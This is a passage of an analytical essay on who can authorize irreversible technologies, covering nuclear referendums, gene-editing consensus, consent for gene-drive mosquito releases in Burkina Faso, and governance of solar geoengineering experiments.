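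Austria did not vote on the Zwentendorf nuclear plant until 1978, when the plant was ready. The country had decided to build it at the end of the 1960s, but according to the Österreichische Mediathek, an audiovisual archive, the news media took little interest in nuclear power until 1976. Voters rejected the plant by about 30,000 votes out of almost 3.2 million, a margin smaller than the 76,000 invalid ballots listed in Surf Wiki's *1978 Austrian nuclear power referendum*. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month. The unused plant eventually cost 14 billion schillings, about €1 billion.

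This investment did not decide the matter, although Collingridge might have expected it to. The vote came after most of the spending but before the reactor had produced any radioactive waste. A public can still prevent an irreversible effect at this stage if it is willing to lose the money. The refusal was reversible for some years, since the owners did not agree to liquidate the plant until 1985.

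The vote may not have measured what Austrians thought of nuclear power. The Haus der Geschichte Österreich, a history museum, recounts that Chancellor Bruno Kreisky hinted he might resign if he lost. The main opposition party, which had supported nuclear power, then campaigned especially hard against the plant. The margin was so small that people voting against Kreisky, rather than against the plant, may have decided the result. He stayed in office and won the next election.

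Finland held its votes before construction. The law gave the council of Eurajoki, the proposed host municipality, a veto over the project. The council agreed in January 2000, the government approved the project that December, and Parliament ratified the decision in May 2001. Eurajoki already had two nuclear reactors, so its residents had experience of the industry, but the jobs and tax revenue from the reactors also gave them a financial reason to agree. Neighbouring municipalities had less financial reason to agree, and they had no veto.

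The operator, Posiva, received its operating licence in October 2026. But World Nuclear News reports that Posiva has announced no starting date and cannot start until the safety authority has made a final inspection. The licence covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in spent fuel, or about 3,300 canisters. Workers would place canisters underground until the 2120s and then seal the tunnels.

Finland's Parliament voted early enough that a refusal would not have wasted a finished repository, but at least 25 years before the first fuel would go underground. Specialists have learned a great deal since then, and many of today's voters were not yet adults at the time. The safety authority can respond to new knowledge by withholding permission, but the public has no scheduled second vote. In France, the law leaves the final closure of a repository to parliament.

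### A binding vote and a temporary ban

The Swiss vote had more direct force than any technology assessment. Farming, consumer and environmental groups had collected signatures for a constitutional amendment to ban the commercial growing of genetically modified crops. The government opposed it. According to the campaign group Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, parliament's lower house split 92 to 92 before its president cast the deciding vote against the amendment, and the upper house rejected it 35 to 10. Voters approved it anyway, and it took effect the same day.

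Turnout was only 42.3%, so fewer than a quarter of eligible voters supported the ban. According to Swissvotes, a database of Swiss referendums, opponents argued that the ban would close off the country's options and harm Swiss research. But a five-year ban on planting closes off few options permanently, and the ban did not cover research.

The Swiss government used the delay to commission a national research programme, which reported in 2012 that it had found no harm to health or the environment from the modified plants it studied. Parliament extended the ban anyway and has renewed it repeatedly since. Many Swiss people objected to the crops for reasons other than safety, such as the future of small farms, so this does not show that the ban was a mistake. But it shows that research cannot end a temporary ban if the disagreement is not mainly about the facts. It would help if supporters of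 such a ban said in advance what evidence would change their minds.

### Eight residents and a laboratory

Cambridge, Massachusetts, offers the best evidence on whether ordinary people can make good technical decisions. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for experiments that combined DNA from different species. Scientists had agreed on safety guidelines at Asilomar the year before, but residents of the crowded city had not agreed to them, and some Harvard biologists opposed the plan. After heated public hearings in June and July, the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, which it later extended.

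The city appointed a review board of eight residents, including a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a businessman. They spent months hearing both sides and questioning scientists. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended allowing the research under the federal guidelines, with added safeguards such as a city committee to oversee the laboratories. The council made these recommendations law in February.

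Later experience supports the board's judgment. The feared epidemics did not happen, and federal officials relaxed their own guidelines within a few years. The board had avoided both a ban that would have stopped useful research and an approval without local safeguards. Its members had more time than most voters have before a referendum, and they had to agree on a text instead of answering yes or no. But this is a single case, and officials chose the eight members, so a different group might have decided differently. The safeguards also covered only laboratories in Cambridge, and a dangerous organism from one in the next city could have reached residents too.

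### What parliament must decide itself

Officials approve most technologies under existing laws, without a vote of this kind. West Germans who lived near a planned nuclear plant could send written objections and argue them at a hearing, but the licensing authority decided. Danzmann, a reactor-safety specialist who disliked many of the protesters, describes the procedure in *The Challenge of Public Hearings as Experienced in the FRG*. Residents had 30 days to object, starting only when the developer's plans were complete. Even Danzmann acknowledged that the public had no direct influence on decisions at the early hearings.

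A farmer near the town of Kalkar went to court to challenge the government's license for a fast breeder reactor there, which would run on plutonium and could produce more of it. A lower court doubted that a general nuclear law of 1959 was enough to permit something so consequential, and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

On 8 August 1978, the Constitutional Court held that the legislature itself must make the essential decisions, especially those that affect basic rights. Whether to use nuclear energy at all was such a decision, because it deeply affected people's freedom and general living conditions. But the court found that parliament had made this decision in 1959 and could leave the detailed safety standards to officials who follow the current state of science. If new developments undermined the original decision, parliament might have a duty to reconsider it.

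The judges also refused to require absolute safety. Nobody can rule out an accident, so such a requirement would forbid almost every technology that needs a licence. Citizens had to accept the small risk that remained.

The ruling sets a useful minimum, since officials cannot introduce a fundamentally new kind of danger without any decision by parliament. It guarantees much less than Finland's procedure, in which Parliament voted on a particular project. Under the German rule, legislators can authorize a whole class of technologies before most of them exist, when Collingridge's dilemma is at its worst. The duty to reconsider is meant to correct this, but it works only if someone recognizes that it applies. The Kalkar reactor was finished in 1985 but never operated. The state government withheld the final permits, and the federal government abandoned the reactor in 1991.

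### Consensus before editing embryos

In December 2015 the organizers of an international summit on gene editing declared that clinical use of heritable editing would be irresponsible until it was safe and effective enough and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. This was asking for more than a parliamentary majority, but they did not say how much agreement would count as consensus or whether it had to be reached in one country or the whole world. They also gave no body the power to decide when it had been reached.

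Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Human Genome Editing*, the philosopher Françoise Baylis, who had helped write the 2015 statement, describes what followed. Prominent scientists condemned He for ignoring the requirement of societal consensus. Yet the organizers of a second summit that same week left the requirement out of their own statement and called for a "responsible translational pathway" towards clinical use. Soon afterwards the heads of three national academies called for broad scientific consensus on how to proceed, not whether to. Geuverink, Houtman and colleagues (2024), in *The need to set explicit goals for human germline gene editing*, find the same shift in international reports since 2015.

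The lawyer Alta Charo, who helped organize the second summit, complained that critics had "weaponized" the phrase "broad societal consensus" to demand an indefinite moratorium. She considered a global consensus impossible and asked whether polls or votes would measure it. In The Hastings Center's *Pursue Public Engagement, but Don’t Expect ‘Broad Societal Consensus’*, the bioethicist Carolyn Riley Chapman gives a reason to doubt that even a single country could reach consensus. Some people believe that an embryo has the same moral status as a person, so they will oppose any method that discards embryos. If consensus means 90% agreement and 15% of people hold this belief, no evidence about safety could produce a consensus.

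The legal scholar Kerry Macintosh objects that people favour the status quo and dwell on bad news, such as He Jiankui's experiment. BioEdge (2025) reports that she would rely on experts and government regulation, and that she considers this democratic because elected legislators make the laws. Her argument is stronger against requiring consensus than against consulting the public, since legislators and experts may share these biases.

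Baylis replies that the process of seeking consensus matters most, and that consensus means neither unanimity nor a simple majority. Her example of success is the rule against growing human embryos in a laboratory for more than 14 days. But Britain adopted that rule through a government committee and an act of Parliament in 1990, despite strong opposition to any embryo research. Wide acceptance came after the decision, which suggests that a society may need an authorized decision before it can reach consensus. The acceptance was also fragile, as Baylis says consensus always is. In 2021 the main international society of stem-cell scientists dropped its absolute ban on longer experiments.

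British legislators again acted without consensus in 2015, when they allowed doctors to replace faulty mitochondria, small structures in cells that carry some DNA of their own. A girl born after this procedure can pass the replacement mitochondria on to her children. The House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, and a regulator still had to license each use. Opponents knew what the question was, who had decided it and how they could campaign to change the law.

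Public discussion can inform such a vote without producing agreement. Dutch researchers held 27 dialogues on heritable editing between 2019 and 2021 and are now running more. Geuverink and colleagues want participants to clarify their differences, and they leave the decision to elected politicians. This avoids having to define consensus, but politicians can ignore the results.

No country's law explicitly permits heritable gene editing, but scientists and companies are working towards it. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports on Origin Genomics, a New York company that hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. The bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that edits may become reversible, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026). Reliable reversal would weaken the case for special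 authorization, since later generations could remove a change they did not want, but it might come too late for a child whom the original edit had already harmed.

South Africa's health-ethics council withdrew its guidance on heritable editing in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates asked for wider consultation. A national dialogue in October 2026 reached no decision. One participant, the legal scholar Donrich Thaldar, argued that the constitutional right to make reproductive choices should cover heritable editing, so the state would have to justify any restriction. If a court agreed, parents would not need the public's permission, and public indecision could no longer prevent editing.

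## Who can consent to the release of a gene drive?

A child born with an edited gene has about an even chance of passing it to each of their own children. A gene drive makes inheritance almost certain, so a few released insects can alter a whole wild population. This makes it hard to say whose agreement a release needs.

### How a gene drive spreads

Mosquitoes, like people, carry two copies of most genes and pass on one of them at random. A homing gene drive changes this in four steps:

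1. Scientists insert the drive into one chromosome. It contains instructions for an enzyme that cuts DNA and for a guide that leads the enzyme to a particular site.
2. In the cells that produce eggs or sperm, the enzyme cuts the partner chromosome at that site.
3. The cell repairs the cut by copying the intact chromosome, including the drive.
4. Both chromosomes now carry the drive, so almost all offspring inherit it, and the process repeats in them.

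Sykes, Bigirwenkya and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural legitimacy*, expect that Target Malaria's planned strain could pass its drive to over 95% of offspring. Suppose the figure is exactly 95%, mosquitoes mate at random and the drive does its carriers no harm. Let *q* be the drive's frequency, meaning its share of all copies of the gene. A proportion *q*² of mosquitoes have two copies of the drive and always pass it on, while 2*q*(1 − *q*) have one copy and pass it on 95% of the time. The frequency in the next generation is therefore

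*q*² + 0.95 × 2*q*(1 − *q*) = 1.9*q* − 0.9*q*²

While the drive is rare, its frequency nearly doubles each generation. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay near its starting frequency.

| Generation | Ordinary gene | Drive with no cost | Drive whose carriers have 20% fewer offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| **5** | 1% | 22% | 8% |
| **7** | 1% | 58% | 18% |
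| **9** | 1% | 95% | 40% |
| **12** | 1% | Over 99% | 90% |

The last column shows why a drive can spread even though it harms its carriers, a property Bonsall describes in *Ecological Risks of Gene Drive Technologies*. In this example, a rare drive spreads as long as its carriers lose less than about 47% of their offspring. Target Malaria wants to use this property to shrink the population of the malaria mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* until there are too few to keep the disease circulating. Other teams want to spread a gene that stops mosquitoes from transmitting the parasite.

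Real drives also encounter genetic resistance. A cell sometimes rejoins the cut ends without copying the drive, which can leave a sequence that the enzyme no longer recognizes. If the gene at that site still works, mosquitoes carrying the changed sequence are immune to the drive, and if the drive makes females infertile, the immune mosquitoes will outbreed the others. A release might therefore fail to control malaria and still leave altered genes in the wild population.

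Some gene drives are designed to stay local. In a split drive, scientists put two essential components in different organisms, so the drive eventually dies out. Researchers have built one in the mosquito that carries dengue, and up to 94% of offspring inherited it. A threshold drive spreads only where it is already common, so a few stray carriers should not establish it elsewhere. Releasing enough unmodified insects could in principle remove it. Scientists could also release a second drive to overwrite the first, but that would spread a new modification instead of restoring the original population.

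### Three standards of consent

Individual informed consent, the rule in medical research, lets anyone affected refuse. Target Malaria follows this rule when its staff collect mosquitoes in someone's bedroom, according to its *How do communities make informed decisions about our work?* (2023). If the same rule governed a release, one resident's refusal would bind everyone else, because no resident can keep released mosquitoes out of the village. *Community engagement and field trials of genetically modified insects and animals* concludes that consent from everyone nearby is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the decision should be collective even if it overrides some people's preferences.

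World Health Organization guidance calls for community authorization, a collective decision, before modified mosquitoes are released, but does not specify how a community should decide or where its boundaries lie. Those boundaries can determine the result. In 2016, voters in the Florida Keys were asked about a trial of modified mosquitoes that carried no gene drive. A majority across the county supported the trial, but a majority in Key Haven, the suburb chosen for it, opposed it. Both electorates could claim to be the community, and the mosquito control board had to look for another site.

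Free, prior and informed consent began as a protection for Indigenous peoples threatened with removal from their land. "Free" excludes coercion and manipulation, "prior" means before the activity starts, and "informed" covers matters such as the activity's purpose, duration and reversibility. George, Kuiken and Delborne (2019), in *Articulating 'free, prior and informed consent' (FPIC) for engineered gene drives*, propose extending this standard to technologies that alter ecosystems and to local communities that are not Indigenous. They want communities to help choose the problem and design the research, instead of approving or rejecting a finished product. Developers would also have to explain the alternatives, including the risks and benefits of doing nothing.

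| Standard | Who could stop a release | Who could not |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual informed consent** | Any affected person | Nobody affected lacks a veto, but those who want the release can lose it to one neighbour |
| **Community authorization** | The community, by a procedure it recognizes | Outvoted residents, and people outside the agreed boundary |
| **Free, prior and informed consent, as extended** | Each affected Indigenous people or local community | Dissenters within each community |

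Involving residents early can change a gene-drive project. On the island of Martha's Vineyard in Massachusetts, researchers want to reduce Lyme disease by altering the mice that infect ticks. After consulting residents, they decided against even a local gene drive and chose another method. George and colleagues acknowledge that these islanders are closer to the researchers in culture and economic standing than the communities in other gene-drive projects are. They also warn that consultations that gave people no power to decide have sometimes been treated as free, prior and informed consent.

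### How one village agreed

Target Malaria first used its approach for a release in Bana, a village of about 760 people in Burkina Faso. On 1 July 2019, its scientists released about 6,400 modified male mosquitoes there to measure how long they lived and how far they flew. The males were sterile and had no gene drive, so the modification could not spread. The trial offered no protection from malaria.

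*Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso* (Pare Toe, Barry and colleagues, 2021) describes how the village decided. Researchers held 35 long interviews and 15 group discussions to learn who made decisions there and whom people trusted. They drew up a list of representatives, checked it with women, young people and ethnic minorities, and presented it to a meeting of the whole village. Four representatives then signed for everyone: the chief, a councillor and two officers of the village development council. They gave their approval in 2018, and the project asked them to confirm it before the release.

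The project also surveyed households four months beforehand. Of 148 people who answered, 143 agreed with the research. But only 76 of 126, or 60%, could describe the release and explain that the males would have no offspring. The interviewers worked for the institute planning the release, so some people may have found it awkward to say no. They also usually spoke to the head of the household. The survey is good evidence that the signatories had not ignored widespread open opposition, but weaker evidence of what every adult privately thought.

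An internal audit, which included one outside expert, used 49 criteria. It found that marginalized groups accepted the representatives, but that the project did not fully understand how power relations might affect the decision. The project dealt with the main shortcomings the audit found before asking for a formal decision.

### A model for fertile mosquitoes

Sterile males soon disappear, but the project's next strain was fertile. Its males produce mostly sons, and the modification can persist for some generations before it declines. The consortium wrote a new procedure for this strain, summarized in Target Malaria's *Our community agreement model* (2023). The model contains 13 commitments and leaves much of the detail to be decided in each place.

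The project and residents jointly draw the boundary of the community and agree on how it will decide, so one village might appoint representatives and another might hold a meeting. The project must check that people understand the proposal, record the decision and let the community monitor whether researchers keep to it. People in "release" communities decide whether mosquitoes may be released. People in surrounding "monitoring" communities receive information and can refuse activities such as mosquito collection on their land, but under the model they do not decide on the release itself.

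The project is less definite about dissent. It promises to acknowledge and account for minority views while respecting the community's decision, and to keep assessing whether that decision is still valid. The published summary sets no level of opposition that would stop a release. If 30% of a village objected, the outcome would depend on the village's chosen procedure and the project's judgment of whether the agreement still held.

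The consortium had hoped to write a model for gene drives and test it with the fertile strain. Sykes and colleagues report that the consortium gave up this plan because too much was unknown, including how a gene-drive trial would work and what regional rules would apply across borders. The approach used in Bana was also hard to extend, since it took over five years of contact with one village.

A participating community can later ask to change or end its agreement. Thizy, Pare Toe and colleagues (2021), in *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research*, present this as a protection for people who disagree. It works for sterile or short-lived strains, because researchers can stop releasing them. Once a self-sustaining drive has been released, a community could end the monitoring but could not stop the drive from spreading.

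### Acceptance, agreement and consent

Moloo, who objected in Project Syndicate to the word "acceptance", visited the area twice before the Bana release. Political authorities in the village centre were hostile to the visit. People on the outskirts talked more freely but knew less about the project, and what they knew came from Target Malaria. Authorities in the nearby village of Nasso had met the project's staff but still had questions. Moloo concluded that the consent of a handful of residents was not enough, particularly since winds can carry mosquitoes hundreds of miles.

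These interviews do not show how common such doubts were, and the project surveyed the village again after Moloo's article appeared. But the interviews point to a problem that a survey cannot fix, which is that people can hardly make an informed choice if everything they know about a technology comes from its developer.

The project's published reply is partly about terminology. Participants in the workshop that Thizy and colleagues describe thought that "consent" suggested the individual rights of patients, and that free, prior and informed consent suited recognized Indigenous peoples, who did not live where the project was working. They also found "acceptance" too one-sided and recommended "community agreement". The project therefore dropped "acceptance", which Moloo had criticized, but did not adopt "consent", which Moloo wanted. Pare Toe and colleagues add that critics overlooked the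 ethics committee and the national biosafety agency's public consultation, though they admit that neither body published its findings before the trial.

Whether a refusal would have stopped the project matters more than whether the agreement is called consent. Target Malaria promised not to go ahead in any village without that village's agreement, so Bana had something close to consent for its own release. Bana's power to refuse depended on that promise, however, and Nasso had no such power.

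### What the law requires

Gene drives fall under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity and its Cartagena Protocol on biosafety. But *Providing a policy framework for responsible gene drive research* notes that these treaties apply only in countries that have joined them and put them into national law. The United States has not joined either treaty.

In November 2018 the convention's members agreed that a release should follow a case-by-case risk assessment. They rejected a full moratorium, which the Royal Society's *Gene drive research* had also opposed. Moloo reports that Target Malaria employees sat on the negotiating teams of at least two African countries. Under the agreement, developers should, where appropriate, "seek or obtain" the consent of affected Indigenous peoples and local communities. A developer who sought consent and was refused could therefore argue that it had complied.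 In 2024 members of the Cartagena Protocol welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives.

At its October 2025 congress, the International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include governments and conservation groups, adopted a policy on synthetic biology that favours judging each use separately. Members also narrowly rejected a moratorium on releasing genetically modified wild species. The votes influence conservation policy but do not bind any government.

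The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *National Gene Drive Policy Guide* (2025), published in 2026, explains how Australia's existing laws would apply to gene drives. Any work with a gene-drive organism needs a licence from the national gene technology regulator, who must consult the public about the risks of a proposed release. Applicants must say whether the drive is designed to stop after a few generations. No one had applied to release a gene-drive organism when the guide was written.

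The guide strongly recommends winning community support and suggests obtaining free, prior and informed consent from First Nations peoples, but gene technology law does not require community support. The regulator also does not weigh a release's benefits. The regulator could therefore license a drive that most residents oppose, or refuse one without considering the lives it might save.

### The halt in Burkina Faso

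In Burkina Faso, a community's agreement counted for little once the state changed its mind. In July 2025 the national biosafety and environmental agencies and the health-research ethics committee approved a release of the fertile mosquito strain, which had no gene drive. According to Target Malaria, the villages involved had agreed. On 11 August the project released about 16,000 of the mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan.

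A week later the authorities ordered the project to stop. *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025) reports that police sealed the laboratories and searched scientists' pockets for mosquitoes. On 22 August the research ministry announced the end of all Target Malaria activities in the country. Scientists killed the mosquitoes in their laboratory, and the government sent a team to spray the village with insecticide.

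A Burkinabè campaign coalition had criticized the release, but the ministry's announcement gave no reason for the halt (Patinvoh, 2025, *Burkina*). Burkina Faso has had a military government since 2022, so the halt is weak evidence of what the public wanted. But any national government, elected or not, normally has the legal power to stop a field trial on its territory, and Souroukoudingan's agreement to the trial did not entitle the village to one.

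The government could still act on its change of mind because the modification was bound to decline even if the spraying missed some insects. With a self-sustaining drive, a week might have been too long, because a few surviving carriers could have restarted the spread.

### Consent beyond the border

A neighbouring country that refused a self-sustaining drive would have little power to keep it out. If stray carriers brought the drive in the earlier example to a frequency of 1% there, it would reach 95% nine generations later. Even if border controls kept out 99 of every 100 carriers, the starting frequency would be 0.01%, and the drive would take only about seven generations longer to reach 95%. A village can agree to host the release, and a state can authorize it on its own territory, but neither can consent on behalf of neighbouring countries.

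Requiring every neighbour's consent delays a release that could save lives. The World Health Organization estimates that malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them young children in Africa. If a gene drive could prevent a fifth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 122,000 more deaths. Think Global Health's *As malaria spreads, Africa needs data on gene edited mosquitos* criticises campaigners for describing the risks of gene drives vividly but not the risks of doing nothing. That criticism is fair when a campaign asks people to make an informed decision, though the benefit of a gene drive is still a forecast.

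Neighbours in a malarial region share an interest in a drive that works. Most of Burkina Faso's neighbours would face the risk but also hope for fewer deaths, whereas those in the invented case of the eleven countries faced only the risk. Agreement should therefore be easier to reach, but a government may still distrust the developer or object to having a foreign decision forced on it. If it explains its objection, the others can answer it or change the plan, which they cannot do with an unexplained refusal like Burkina Faso's.

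Regional organizations are the most plausible bodies to decide whether to release a gene drive. Sykes and colleagues suggest that the African Union and West Africa's economic community, ECOWAS, could start discussing what affected countries owe one another. However, Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left ECOWAS in January 2025, so its decision would not bind three countries that a West African drive could easily reach. The African Union has a wider membership, but its members would need to accept a decision procedure, including whether one state can block the rest, before anyone proposes a particular release.

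A local drive could make some of these decisions easier. If a split or threshold drive stayed within one district, consent from the people there would cover most of those affected, and they could withdraw it later. Such a drive would probably need repeated releases, which are expensive and difficult in remote areas. Its developers would also have to show that it stays local, because people in neighbouring villages would not have agreed to the release.

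Seeking wider consent does less harm if talks begin early. Developers' field studies still use strains without a drive, so governments can negotiate now without delaying the release of a finished drive. If they wait until a drive is ready, each month of talks could mean deaths that the drive would have prevented, and developers will have a much stronger argument for going ahead without neighbouring countries' consent.

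## Who can authorize solar geoengineering?

A gene drive can spread only as far as its species does, so a developer can at least list the countries that would need to agree. Particles in the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather, circle the globe within weeks, so a decision to put enough of them there to cool the climate would affect people in every country.

The method, stratospheric aerosol injection, imitates large volcanic eruptions. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released at least 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, and the resulting haze cooled the Earth by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. Aircraft could produce a similar haze and keep renewing it. Talati (2025) writes in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* that scientists understand the likely effect on global temperature reasonably well, but not the effects on regional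 rainfall, monsoons and farming. Some regions might benefit while others face new dangers.

### The difficulty of stopping

Solar geoengineering can be hard to reverse safely, although it looks more reversible than a gene drive because its particles fall out of the air within a few years. The particles mask the warming from greenhouse gases without removing the gases. If the flights that release them stopped after decades, the masked warming would return quickly, an effect known as termination shock.

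If particles had held temperatures down by 1°C for 50 years and then disappeared, about 0.6°C of warming would return within five years and 0.8°C within ten, before counting any new emissions. This calculation assumes that 60% of the climate's full response to a change arrives quickly, with a time constant of four years, and that the rest takes centuries. Forster and colleagues estimated in 2025 that human activity is warming the planet by about 0.27°C per decade, so the rebound over the first decade would be about three times as fast.

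The speed of warming matters most to living things that have to move to stay in a suitable climate. Trisos and colleagues (2018) modelled a solar geoengineering programme that ran for 50 years and then ended suddenly. After it ended, species would typically have to move more than 10 kilometres a year to stay at the same temperature.

A government could avoid the shock by phasing the particles out. Over a 50-year phase-out, the same 1°C of warming would return at about 0.2°C per decade. People could therefore end the programme only slowly, and a parliament elected to end it might finish its term with most of the phase-out still ahead. Baur and colleagues (2023) found that even a programme meant only to lower the peak of global warming could easily last more than a century.

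Researchers disagree about how likely a sudden stop would be. Parker and Irvine (2018) argue that if a few powerful countries ran the programme together and kept spare equipment, only an extreme catastrophe could end it abruptly. If a breakdown had a 0.5% chance each year, the chance of at least one in a century would be 39%. A backup that worked nine times in ten would cut this to about 5%, but only if several governments kept cooperating for the whole century.

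### Models, experiments and deployment

| | Effect on the atmosphere | Whose agreement is at issue | What it needs now |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computer modelling** | None | Nobody's in particular | Funding and ordinary scientific review |
| **Small outdoor experiment** | A few kilograms of particles, or some sea spray | People near the site, and perhaps many more | Local permits and whatever the funder requires |
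| **Deployment** | Millions of tonnes of particles, renewed for decades | Everyone's | No international body has the job of deciding |

The dispute over who can authorize solar geoengineering is about outdoor experiments. Almost nobody thinks a computer model needs public permission, and few people think a single laboratory or company could authorize deployment.

The case for treating small-scale field experiments like any other research is that they barely affect the environment. Talati mentions releases of about a kilogram of particles, far less than an aeroplane emits in one flight. In *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, O'Loughlin and Visioni (2025) see the experiments as mainly useful for improving parts of climate models and finding further gaps in those models. They would judge an experiment by its rigour, safety, usefulness and transparency.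 An experiment may also show that a method does not work, which would help opponents of geoengineering.

Opponents of solar geoengineering experiments mostly accept that the physical risk is tiny. They object that each experiment makes the technology look more normal and gives more people a stake in using it. *Towards legitimacy of the solar geoengineering research enterprise* (Frumhoff and Stephens, 2018) argued that the research itself posed geopolitical risks, and that outdoor tests needed meaningful public engagement because so few people had heard of the idea.

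A permit office cannot settle the dispute over outdoor experiments, because it assesses a release's effects on air and water, not where the research might lead. The opponents' argument would be weak if deployment required separate approval from a body able to refuse it. No such body exists, so they have some reason to oppose the experiments themselves. Applying the German court's reasoning in the Kalkar case could meet their concern. Parliament would decide whether the country should pursue outdoor research at all, and officials would then license each experiment.

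### A balloon flight in Sweden

Harvard scientists proposed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, in 2014. They wanted to release up to a few kilograms of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, from a balloon and measure how the particles behaved. Legal Planet's *UCLA law faculty weigh in on solar geoengineering experiment at Harvard* (2020) reports that forty environmental and civil-society groups opposed the experiment outright, despite its "negligible physical risks".

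In 2021 the Keutsch Group, the Harvard laboratory behind the project, planned a flight from Kiruna, in the Swedish part of the Saami homeland, to test the balloon's steering and communications. The balloon would have carried no particles. The group pointed out that more than 300 balloons had flown in the stratosphere in 2019 alone, but it promised not to fly without a formal recommendation from an independent advisory committee set up by Harvard.

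The Saami Council, which represents Saami organizations in four countries, and Swedish environmental groups wrote to that committee in February 2021. In their *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, they complained that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society at large. The committee recommended suspending the flight until it had heard from the public, including Indigenous people. At the end of March, Harvard and the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, called off the flight. Harvard cancelled the whole experiment in March 2024.

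The Saami Council had no legal veto, but its objection succeeded because Harvard had voluntarily limited its own freedom to proceed and because the launch company could decline the job. As in Bana, the power to refuse depended on a promise by the people who wanted to proceed.

It is harder to say what consent would have looked like here. In *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard*, the Saami Council granted that the test might have had no effect on the surroundings. The council opposed it as a first step towards legitimizing a technology that makes humans "masters of nature", and saw no acceptable reason to allow the project in Sweden "or elsewhere". Better consultation or a safer balloon could not have met that objection. The Saami had as good a claim as anyone to reject the technology, but if every community with such a claim could veto a test anywhere, a single refusal would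 end the research worldwide. A veto over flights from Kiruna is easier to defend, although the team would only have looked for another site.

### Sea spray in Alameda

Another method is marine cloud brightening, in which ships would spray fine sea salt into low clouds to make them reflect more sunlight. In 2024 a University of Washington team began testing sprayers on the deck of the USS *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California. The team checked that it was complying with the law but did not arrange any public engagement in advance. According to Talati, residents and local officials did not know the full scope of the work until it had started.

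Alameda's city council stopped the experiment, although independent studies had found no harm to health or the environment. The city had more power than the Saami Council because it was the ship's landlord, and it said the experiment broke the terms of the lease. The city council was elected and had the right to make this decision, but its authority covered only the pier, so it could not have stopped the same sprayer on a ship at sea.

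Talati concludes from both cases that engagement has to start early. Some researchers have concluded instead that they should be less open. Two cancellations are too few to tell who is right. The Harvard team was much more open than the Alameda team and still failed, though Talati, who sat on Harvard's committee, thinks its engagement started too late.

### Britain's conditions for outdoor work

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body, has tried to write the conditions down before the experiments begin. Its £56.8 million programme funds 22 teams, five of them with outdoor experiments. ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance* sets out the main requirements:

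- The effects must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible, and nothing toxic may be released.
- Independent experts assess the legal and environmental questions, and local people see the findings.
- The project goes on hold if local support is insufficient.
- An independent committee makes a recommendation, which ARIA publishes, and ARIA's chief executive decides.

The 24-hour limit is hard to meet in the stratosphere, where particles can stay up for a year or more. The programme's one stratospheric experiment avoids this problem by releasing nothing. ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* explains that a glider will carry milligrams of mineral dust up in a container and bring all of it back.

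The first outdoor experiment began in January 2026 in Arctic Canada, where a team pumps seawater onto sea ice to thicken it. ARIA's chief executive, Ilan Gur, said in *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025) that he was satisfied that the communities of Cambridge Bay and Qikiqtarjuaq had given free, prior and informed consent. He did not require consent from the national and international Inuit organizations, but told the programme to work towards it "over time". He also asked the team to tell residents how it would record dissent and how they could withdraw consent.

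These are better safeguards than the Harvard and Alameda experiments had, and the consent of two communities may be enough for an experiment on ice that melts in summer. But ARIA itself decides whether local support is sufficient, and its committee can only advise. The chief executive answers to Parliament, but the law that created ARIA lets it choose its own programmes, so this programme began without a parliamentary vote. The conditions also apply only to projects that ARIA funds.

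### A company that writes its own rules

Stardust Solutions, an American-Israeli company, has raised $75 million since 2023 to develop reflective particles and the equipment to spread and monitor them. The company wants governments as customers, according to *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026).

Stardust Solutions has promised not to deploy its system without government approval, but reports differ on whose approval it means. In 2025, Heatmap News' *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million* described a promise to wait for "global governments". Hiar's *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (2026) describes a promise to wait until a national government decides that the technology is safe and necessary. This difference matters because the unilateralist's curse applies if any one government can approve deployment.

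In April 2026 Stardust published guiding principles, which it called a voluntary code of conduct, and a 14-page paper on safety. The paper called for harmless materials, systems that can be scaled up or down, and precise monitoring. Marianna Linz, a stratospheric physicist quoted in SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans*, found many of the principles reasonable but said the company was violating them, because it promised transparency but had shared nothing specific about its research. Stardust partly addressed this criticism in May by revealing that its particles were made of silica and releasing six studies, as Hiar (2026) reports in *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*.

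The Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG), a non-profit that Talati founded, raises an objection that disclosure does not answer. Its managing director, Michael Thompson (2026), writes in *Reading the Signals* that "legitimacy is not something one can author for oneself". He acknowledges that Stardust itself calls deployment premature, but he worries that presenting a finished system together with a plan for how states should coordinate its use makes deployment the public question before anyone has settled who should have a say. Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, told SRM360 that the debate should move on from whether to do research to what a safe option would look like.

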